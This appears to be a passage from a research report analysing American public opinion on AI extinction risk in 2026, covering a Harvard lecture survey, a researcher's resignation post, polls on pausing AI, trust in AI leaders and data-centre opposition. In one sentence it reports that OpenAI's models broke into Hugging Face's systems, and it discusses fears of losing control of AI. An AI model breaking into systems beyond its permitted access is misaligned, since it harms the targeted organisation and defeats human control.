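The third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports what an audience thought before and after hearing at length the argument that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The speaker is therefore also one of the study's two authors.

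They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Including disempowerment raises the answers because it adds outcomes that humans survive. The assumption also raises them, because someone who expects governments to step in would give a lower figure without it.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the two figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. A median can jump from one range to the next when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

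Those who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. The groups' estimates before the talk did not differ significantly, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The natural explanation is that the arguments were new to them, while the others had already taken those arguments into account. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. After an hour of unfamiliar arguments, someone might well decide that they had known "a little" and not "a moderate amount", which would exaggerate the pattern.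 The last row is based on two people.

### What the Harvard figures can't show

The people who came to a lecture with that title were more worried about AI than most. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A national poll in 2023 had found 70% agreement, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40%. The audience's median estimate of the risk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question.

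Dropout between the two surveys was a second source of selection. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. Some may have left because they were bored or unconvinced. If none of those 40 would have changed their answer, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. But something that evening did push answers upwards. Careless answering should lower about as many answers as it raises, and if the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of 29 or more going up would be about 1 in 17,000.

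The change in estimates could partly have been politeness. After an hour with a speaker who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, an audience knows which answer the speaker wants. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. But the correlation is weak (0.29), and someone who wanted to please the speaker could also report more confidence.

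The researchers also measured the Harvard audience's opinions only once after the talk, while it was still fresh. Battiston and colleagues could no longer detect the effect of their statements about jobs after two months. The effect of an hour's discussion may last longer than that of a short statement, but nobody has surveyed the Harvard audience again to check.

### A poor slogan can still be a persuasive argument

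The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the Harvard talk appeared to succeed with extinction, the theme that came last in the message test. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe, and hearing Soares speak for an hour raises her estimate to 30%. If a pollster then asks which message would get her to sign a petition, she may still choose the one about her son's chatbot, because she can see that problem at home and knows what she wants done about it. Her higher estimate would count as a success for the talk, even though her choice of message would lower extinction's ranking in the message test.

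The amount of time matters as well. Trippenbach and colleagues tested one-sentence messages, whereas the Harvard audience listened for an hour and could ask questions. Most people will never spend that long on the subject. Reception, in Zaller's terms, was also not a problem in the lecture hall, because everyone there had come to hear the message. A leaflet or television advertisement has to get people's attention first.

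The Engagious script started with jobs and children and reached catastrophe later, which suggests a way to combine the two. The message test could not have detected any benefit from that order, because it tested each message separately. Engagious's tests don't show whether the order helped either, because no group heard about catastrophe first.

Campaigners may also need different messages for different audiences. According to the forum post that advises against leading with extinction, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction theme to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. This is one supporter's account, not a test, but a legislator who agrees to a meeting has more in common with the Harvard audience than with a stranger who has just picked up a leaflet.

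## The warnings of September 2026 and the polls around them

In September 2026, a warning about human extinction reached more people in two days than any experiment could. The month is the closest thing there is to a natural experiment on this subject, meaning an event outside researchers' control that exposes people to a message at a known time. If a pollster asks similar samples the same question just before and just after such an event, a jump in the answers suggests that the event caused it.

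The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because it has no control group of people who missed the news. Several warnings also came within days of one another, so we could not tell which of them people had responded to even if the polls showed a clear jump.

### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's opposition

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned on Tuesday 8 September and gave his reasons on X. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound measured in the press express the same fear in private.

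Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising highly capable AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

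The time frames in these statements are easy to confuse. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, but Hubinger's 10% estimate covers ten years. Axios combined the two and reported a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Readers who took Hubinger's estimate as the risk by 2030 would have thought he was considerably more alarmed than he was.

Days before Coxon resigned, Sam Altman and others at OpenAI had also said that AI was quickly entering a scary phase. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better ways to align it, he expects people to "permanently lose control of it", in which case most people could die (Axios). By 12 September Dario Amodei had published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now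 Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman endorsed it.

Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause development. President Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

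### Why this post spread when earlier ones did not

Coxon was not the first researcher to leave an AI company over safety and say so publicly. Lichtenberg compares the reach of three resignation posts.

| Who resigned | Company | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million in about two days |

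Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's. Lichtenberg is wrong to write of "over 100 million accounts", because one person can add several views by scrolling past a post several times. X's users also live all over the world, and those in the United States are not a cross-section of Americans. A poll that asked people whether they had heard of Coxon would measure far better how many received the warning.

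The simplest difference between the posts is their wording. Leike complained that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A reader could easily have taken his post for a dispute about how to run a company, though Lichtenberg calls it nearly identical to Coxon's. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Coxon told readers that AI might kill them, gave a date, and said that the people building it agreed with him.

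It probably also mattered that current employees confirmed the warning. Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply made it "vastly more explosive". Hubinger seemed to be speaking against his employer's interest. But some readers would not have taken his reply as confirmation. They saw it as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

Support from insiders can't be enough by itself. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July without setting off anything comparable. But that letter never mentioned extinction. Perhaps a post needs both a blunt claim and colleagues' support to get that kind of reaction.

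Lichtenberg gives much weight to anger over data centres, which were barely a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all place the shift to majority opposition in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year.

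Most of this anger has little to do with extinction. When Quinnipiac University offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But in an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news about AI's energy use also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity, so anger about bills could have made people more willing to believe the worst about AI. That anger doesn't explain the timing very well, because opposition to data centres was already widespread when the July letter came out.

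OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which made loss of control seem less hypothetical. Most people in Engagious's August groups had not heard about it. If that was typical, the incident may have affected public opinion mainly by making journalists, politicians and AI workers, who knew of it, readier to take Coxon seriously and share his post.

Lichtenberg's last explanation is a cascade, in which people share and believe a claim because so many others already have. Researchers find that something arbitrary can start one, such as which large account shares a post first. This would explain how Coxon's post got 100 times as many views as Sharma's without being 100 times more convincing. But the explanation is hard to refute, since one could say the same of any post that took off. Hourly view counts from X would help test it. A surge that began only after Hubinger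 replied would favour confirmation, while one that began when a few famous accounts shared the post would favour a cascade.

One post isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and more than one could be true. The most plausible account is that a blunt claim, backed by people in a position to know, reached an audience that already disliked the industry, and that luck affected how far it spread.

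### What pollsters found that month

Politico published a poll of over 2,000 adults on 16 September. Landymore reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* puts the figure at 63%. Landymore says only that the interviews took place in September, but the poll included a question on whether AI leaders' warnings are a marketing stunt, which suggests that it was conducted after at least some of the news.

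Four more polls appeared over the next three weeks: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one by AP-NORC (2026), a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago.

| Pollster | Date | Main finding on risk or pace |
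|---|---|---|
| Politico | Published 16 September | About two-thirds see at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people |
| YouGov, for *The Economist* | Interviews 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
| AP-NORC | Interviews 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast |
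| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | 73% are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |

These results are consistent with no change in opinion since The Argument's poll from late May and early June, in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely. Politico's respondents chose from a scale, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could wipe out humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nil. "Likely" falls somewhere between "moderate" and "almost certain", so a figure between 63% and 17%, such as 27%, fits Politico's results.

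People may also use "moderate" for very different probabilities. One person might mean a 40% chance and another a 5% chance, which would be moderate for a plane crash or a fatal side effect. Someone who agreed exactly with the median AI researcher could therefore have given almost any answer on Politico's scale.

The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll comes from a question that was even easier to agree with. Respondents only had to be "somewhat concerned" that "future" systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a person who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could agree. In March, YouGov had asked a stronger question, about whether a technology (not necessarily AI) *will cause* the end of the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned, including 14% who were "very" concerned,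 compared with 38% who were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll.

In YouGov's poll, 14% of respondents had no view, compared with only 2% in Quinnipiac's, but this explains little of the gap. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to 48% and Quinnipiac's to 74%. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the six months between the polls, or the method, since Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone and YouGov surveys them online. We can't tell how much each contributed.

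In March, Quinnipiac had also found that 38% were very concerned about AI in general. It is odd that just as many were very concerned about human survival in September, because people also worry about AI for many other reasons. The match may be a coincidence, or many respondents may have expressed the same unease both times and would have done so whichever danger the interviewer mentioned.

Coxon and Hubinger feared that people would lose control of AI, but the public worried more about people misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Malicious use was also the most common worry among the AI researchers the London team surveyed.

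### Pause, slow down or carry on

Politico found that 48% of adults thought AI was advanced enough that companies should pause development. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Trump voters split 44% to 40%. The overall figure is below the midpoint between the two groups, so adults who voted for neither candidate were probably the least likely to want a pause, perhaps because people who follow politics less had heard less about the warnings.

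CBS News, by contrast, concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results help explain the difference. Its poll offered four options, and 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Politico's poll, as Landymore describes it, offered only a choice between pausing and continuing, and many people who wanted a slower pace seem to have chosen the pause.

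So "half of Americans want to pause AI" and "fewer than a third do" both fairly describe opinion in the same month. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban, their answers also depended on which alternatives it offered. Together, Quinnipiac's two groups make up 77% who wanted companies to at least slow down, which was what Amodei had just proposed.

Support for rules was higher still. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. When Gallup had earlier asked about keeping safety rules even if development slowed, 80% were in favor and 9% against. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that support rose, but a large rise is unlikely. Most people who wanted such rules in late September must already have wanted them before the public had heard of Coxon.

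### What repeated questions show

Quinnipiac had twice before asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and it repeated the question in September.

| In day-to-day life, AI will do | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share answering "more harm" rose 11 points in the year before March and then barely changed. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so the true change lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. The warnings could have had a small effect, but they did not cause another rise as large as the earlier one.

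However, this question is a poor measure of fear of extinction. A nurse who uses AI to write up her notes may become convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone and still think AI does her more good than harm day to day. The lack of change counts against the idea that the warnings turned people against AI in general, but it can't rule out a rise in the specific fear Coxon described.

A Morning Consult survey for Sacher and colleagues came closer to a proper before-and-after test by accident. The share of adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in September. With samples in the thousands, a rise that large would be hard to attribute to chance. Hearing AI's builders call it frighteningly powerful may have made people more willing to believe that it will be powerful. But the question was about AI's ability, not its danger,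 and any impressive AI news in those weeks could have had the same effect.

### YouGov's rise among liberals

YouGov appears to have found a much larger shift. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If each survey included about 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real.

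The rise may have nothing to do with Coxon. YouGov seems to number its articles roughly in order, and this one's number falls between those of its 28–31 August poll and its British article on the week's warnings. That places it in the first half of September, so the interviews could easily have taken place before 8 September. The summary figures don't settle this, and without field dates the poll can't be used to test the post's effect.

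Even if the interviews took place in the week after the post, liberals could have changed their minds at any time over three years. Some of the party difference already existed by March 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about a technology ending humanity. Liberals have also had other reasons to sour on AI. Its leading companies have grown closer to a Republican administration that opposes slowing them down, and people who distrust both may find it easier to imagine AI leading to disaster.

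The series did not rise steadily either. YouGov's figure for all adults was 46% in 2023, but MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. Anyone who compares only 2023 with 2026 misses this ten-point fall and may underestimate how steeply the figure rose afterwards.

YouGov headed its report on the poll of 18–21 September with the claim that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". Its British branch responded to the week's warnings by publishing *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both conflict with Quinnipiac's flat result, unless people grew more afraid of AI's risks without changing their view of its place in daily life, which is quite possible. But "increasingly" could describe a change over a week or over three years, so a rise that began in 2024 and reached a new high in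 September would justify the same headline.

### Why 64% is not a fall from 71%

AP-NORC's finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast" isn't comparable with the 71% that YouGov reported in May, for the reasons shown in the table, so the lower figure isn't necessarily good news for the industry. The April figure comes from a Politico poll, which Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reproduces.

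| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, April 2026 | 44% | Not given | Not given |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

These polls don't show whether worry about the pace of AI rose or fell, because each comparison is between different pollsters, who used different questions and samples. Worry appears to fall by 7 points if the comparison starts from YouGov's first May poll, and to rise by 20 if it starts from Politico's April poll.

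The "about right" answers make a real fall even less likely. Their share was 27% in both the first May poll and the September poll, so nearly all of the difference comes from the share saying AI was moving too *slowly*, which was 2% in May and 8% in AP-NORC's September poll. Two weeks of extinction warnings are unlikely to have made more people say that. A difference in who took part is a more plausible explanation, because AP-NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while YouGov relies on volunteers.

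Leaving out undecided respondents brought the spring polls into line with one another, but it doesn't bring AP-NORC's poll into line with them. Among people who chose one of the three answers, the figure is 65% in AP-NORC's poll and between 71% and 75% in the spring polls from Pew and YouGov. No one can say which way opinion is moving until AP-NORC asks its own question again in the same words.

AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten people thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) mentions both goals in its subtitle. Only about half thought promoting innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, which was Trump's reason for not slowing down.

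Respondents could call every goal important, so these figures don't show which they would choose if keeping control meant losing jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to Ortutay and Sanders but said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own.

### Did Republicans follow Trump?

About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). A similar gap existed six months earlier, so the gap alone doesn't show that Trump's opposition to a slowdown made Republicans less worried about AI, as it should have if voters take their positions from the politicians they trust.

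| | Very concerned about AI, Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Call AI's risks very serious, YouGov, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49% | 53% |
| Independents | 42% | 45% |
| Republicans | 28% | 29% |

These are different questions from different pollsters, so the small increases are not evidence that opinion changed. The table would probably still show a large new split between the parties despite the different wording, but the gap between them is 21 points in one column and 24 in the other.

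Many Republicans may not have known Trump's position on AI, and if so, it could not have changed their opinions. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance and almost none were unsure, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Asked about their own priority for AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation.

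Later that month, 67% of adults told AP-NORC that they disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Most of them were probably rating Trump in general rather than his AI policy, including his refusal to slow down, since 69% disapproved of his performance as president overall and 73% of his handling of the economy. *Trump and AI* also supports this interpretation, since it found that 52% disapproved of his AI policy and 29% had no opinion of it.

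Voters of the two parties agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and equal shares of both groups were "almost certain". They differed by 14 points on whether to pause. If Trump keeps arguing that a slowdown would hand victory to China, the gap on pausing will probably widen first, because he is disputing what to do about AI more than whether it is dangerous.

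### Whether any effect lasted

AP-NORC finished its interviews 20 days after Coxon's post, when the news was still fresh. There is little evidence from later in the autumn. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 7 October, in which most voters said that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted new rules. Concern had evidently lasted a month. But 68% of the Annenberg center's respondents had already said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so the October result could reflect views that people held before September.

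Polling after the last famous warnings, in 2023, suggests that fear of extinction can fade while a general dislike of AI persists. By the end of 2024, YouGov's measure of concern about AI ending the human race had fallen ten points. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life hardly moved in the Pew series that McClain and Park updated. Perhaps people kept encountering AI at work and in their children's homework, while the warnings dropped out of the news. Any fear the September warnings raised could fade too, unless new incidents keep reminding people of them.

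Two existing surveys could still provide a better test. In August 2026, just before the warnings, the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name likely causes of human extinction, and 34% named AI unprompted. A new round would ask the same question, but each sample has only 300 people, so the figure would have to reach about 42% before chance became an unlikely explanation for the rise. YouGov's weekly polls for *The Economist* have larger samples, and a question asked in both the last days of August and mid-September would narrow the gap between polls to two or three weeks.

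Even those might miss a modest effect. If the warnings reached only 30% of adults and moved them as much as Battiston and colleagues' gloomy statement did, national opinion would shift by about 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small when opinion is evenly divided, a pollster would need to interview about 9,800 people before the warnings and another 9,800 after. AP-NORC, which had one of the larger samples that month, interviewed 2,140.

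## Trust in company leaders and the backlash against AI

In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. But in a Politico poll that month, reported by Landymore, only 26% called the same leaders' warnings of extinction a marketing stunt. If both figures are right, at least 48% of adults (74 − 26) distrust the leaders without calling their warnings a stunt.

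### Distrusting the speaker but not the warning

People can believe a warning from someone they distrust if it goes against the speaker's own interest, as when a tobacco executive admits that cigarettes kill. If that explains the gap, people should find AI leaders' warnings more believable than their promises. Evidence from Engagious's dial tests is mixed. Participants rejected many of the industry's promises, but conservatives also rejected the leaders' warnings.

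People who conclude from the warnings that AI developers are reckless can consistently believe the warnings and distrust the developers, because the belief is their reason for the distrust.

Others may not have needed to trust anyone, because the warning matched what they already feared. In The Argument's poll, taken more than three months before Coxon resigned, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. That is too few to explain the whole overlap, though many more thought disaster was possible.

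The wording surely matters too. "Marketing stunt" is a harsh accusation, and people who reject it don't necessarily accept the warning. They may be unsure, or think the leaders are sincere but wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport took the last view in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, an angry essay from the day after Coxon resigned. He doubts that the systems in question can become superintelligent by themselves, and he suspects that the companies' leaders believe in a kind of technological salvation and see themselves as prophets. Newport would presumably not call the warnings a stunt, but he is very hostile to the companies.

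People express much more suspicion when asked a milder question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. About 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. The other 33% didn't know. Among people with a view, 64% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

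This doesn't contradict Politico's result, since one question is about a danger and the other is about a remedy. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still be suspicious of an AI company that offers to write the safety rules. To find out which explanation matters most, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they trust the leaders, whether they think the warnings are sincere, and whether they think the warnings are true.

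Trust was already low before September. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 figures. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI but don't develop it, so these figures aren't comparable with Quinnipiac's.

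### Forecasts of lost jobs and doom

More Americans seem to dislike AI than like it, though people disagree about why. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

Some people in the AI industry blame the backlash on what its leaders have said. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, objected that some of this talk was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, reports that Lehane criticised both "doomers" and people who promise a life of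 leisure at the beach. He wanted companies to explain how AI would benefit ordinary families.

Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, made a similar complaint in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He said that technology people "have never been great communicators", and cited an early Google advertisement about a father writing to his daughter as an example of how to do better. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues more bluntly that founders told people their product could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed it. Its examples include Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

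The experiments on AI messages give this account some support. A gloomy article about AI lowered readers' opinion of the technology at least twice as much as a hopeful article raised it. People's expectations are also hard to explain by the state of the job market. When Lehane spoke, American unemployment was 4.3%, employers had added 178,000 jobs the month before, and most executives in a study of 6,000 had seen little effect from AI. People who expected mass job losses must have got the idea mainly from elsewhere, such as forecasts or news of layoffs at individual companies.

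Gallup's figures partly fit this account as well.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Ages 18–29: AI does more harm than good | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| All adults: AI will reduce the number of jobs | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. They are the most likely to hold or want the entry-level jobs that Amodei talked about. But three-quarters of all adults already expected AI to cut jobs two years before his forecast, so he can't have given most of them the idea. The share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good has also only returned to its 2023 level. The change that needs explaining is mostly among young adults, who may have been reacting to forecasts, their own search for work or AI's effect on their education.

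The industry's extinction warnings of September 2026 were the bluntest yet, but they did no visible damage to AI's general reputation. Quinnipiac found no rise in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% on 1–5 October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the rise is within the range of chance and the fall is just outside it. Lehane may still be right about the effect of years of job forecasts.

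### Power bills and data centres

Another explanation is that people turned against AI because of its effects on their towns and electricity bills, regardless of what its makers said. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) provides the clearest data over time, from online surveys of registered voters.

| Opposed to building data centres | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
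|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In their local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| Near their own home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

Gallup found an even larger majority in March 2026, when 71% of the people it interviewed opposed a local data centre for AI, including 48% who strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The warnings of September 2026 came months later, so they can't have caused any of this.

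Amodei's forecast came in May 2025, just before the steepest rise, so the timing is consistent with an effect. But large projects by Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also became visible across the country in 2025, and an experiment by Change Research suggests that the projects matter more than the forecast. In April 2026, Change Research told half its respondents that data centres power technologies such as AI, and described data centres to the other half without mentioning AI. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, a gap only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce. Mentioning AI made hardly any difference to opposition to local projects. If voters disliked data centres because they feared for their jobs, mentioning AI should have increased opposition more, unless nearly everyone already associated data centres with AI.

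People's reasons for opposing data centres are mostly local. In December 2025, 65% of voters told Change Research that they were very concerned about data centres' effect on energy prices. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Most Americans Oppose AI Data Centers In Their Communities, New Poll Shows* reports that Gallup's respondents most often mentioned water and energy use (18% each), followed by pollution (16%). Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) found that whether people expected a data centre to make their community a better or worse place to live mattered more than any other factor, including electricity prices.

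This is good evidence about attitudes to data centres, but weaker evidence about attitudes to AI. The Annenberg center's panel showed that people can become much angrier about data centres without thinking worse of AI. The two attitudes may be more closely linked among young adults. Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that young adults are driving a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education.

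Bills, water and noise therefore seem to account for most of the opposition to data centres, while expected job losses are a more plausible reason for the dislike of AI itself. Leaders' forecasts probably strengthened a fear of job losses that most people already had.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics of hype suspect that the leaders' alarm helps sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is, since buyers would expect a machine that could outwit humanity to be able to handle a bank's paperwork. Amodei repeated his warning of an employment crisis just after Anthropic had restricted a new model because of its power. Altman called it "fear-based marketing".

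The advertising theory is most convincing for job forecasts. Employers may welcome the prediction that "AI could replace half your junior staff" because it would lower their costs, even though it threatens the staff. Angelo notes that such statements may help justify the high valuations of AI companies. If the statements are meant for investors and corporate customers, they could be good marketing and still make the public hostile. Public distrust is therefore not evidence against the theory.

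Other facts count against it. Altman made his remark about the end of the world in 2015, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Coxon resigned before giving his warning, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to attract customers. Lehane, who manages OpenAI's reputation, wanted less of this talk. And Altman made his accusation against a competitor.

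The theory is about leaders' motives, and a sincere warning can still attract investors. Comparing what leaders tell investors with what they say in private would be better evidence than any opinion poll. If Coxon is right that executives express the same fear in private, that counts against the theory.

### The duty to warn

Coxon and the colleagues who supported him don't think it matters whether a warning makes AI unpopular. If the people building a technology think it has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, then everyone is exposed to a risk that hardly anyone has agreed to. Keeping quiet to protect the industry's image would deny people the chance to object. On this view, a backlash may be people refusing their consent once they know the risk.

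Lehane's best reply is that the alarming forecasts "haven't come to fruition". Whether a forecast has come true is a fair test of some predictions, but he was speaking less than a year after Amodei's jobs forecast. Nobody can use this test for extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm the prediction. The duty to warn depends on whether speakers have good reason to believe the danger is real, and neither the polls nor the timing of the backlash can show whether they do.

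Newport raises a harder problem, which is that the people giving the warning are still building AI. He wants the companies to stop strengthening one kind of system, AI agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and argues this would cost them almost no revenue. Someone who believes the 10% figure would seem to have a stronger duty to stop than to warn. Employees could reply that less careful rivals would carry on without them. But a listener who doesn't accept that reply will hear the warning as an admission of wrongdoing, and the natural response is anger at the speaker.

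### Violence, blocked projects and the industry's response

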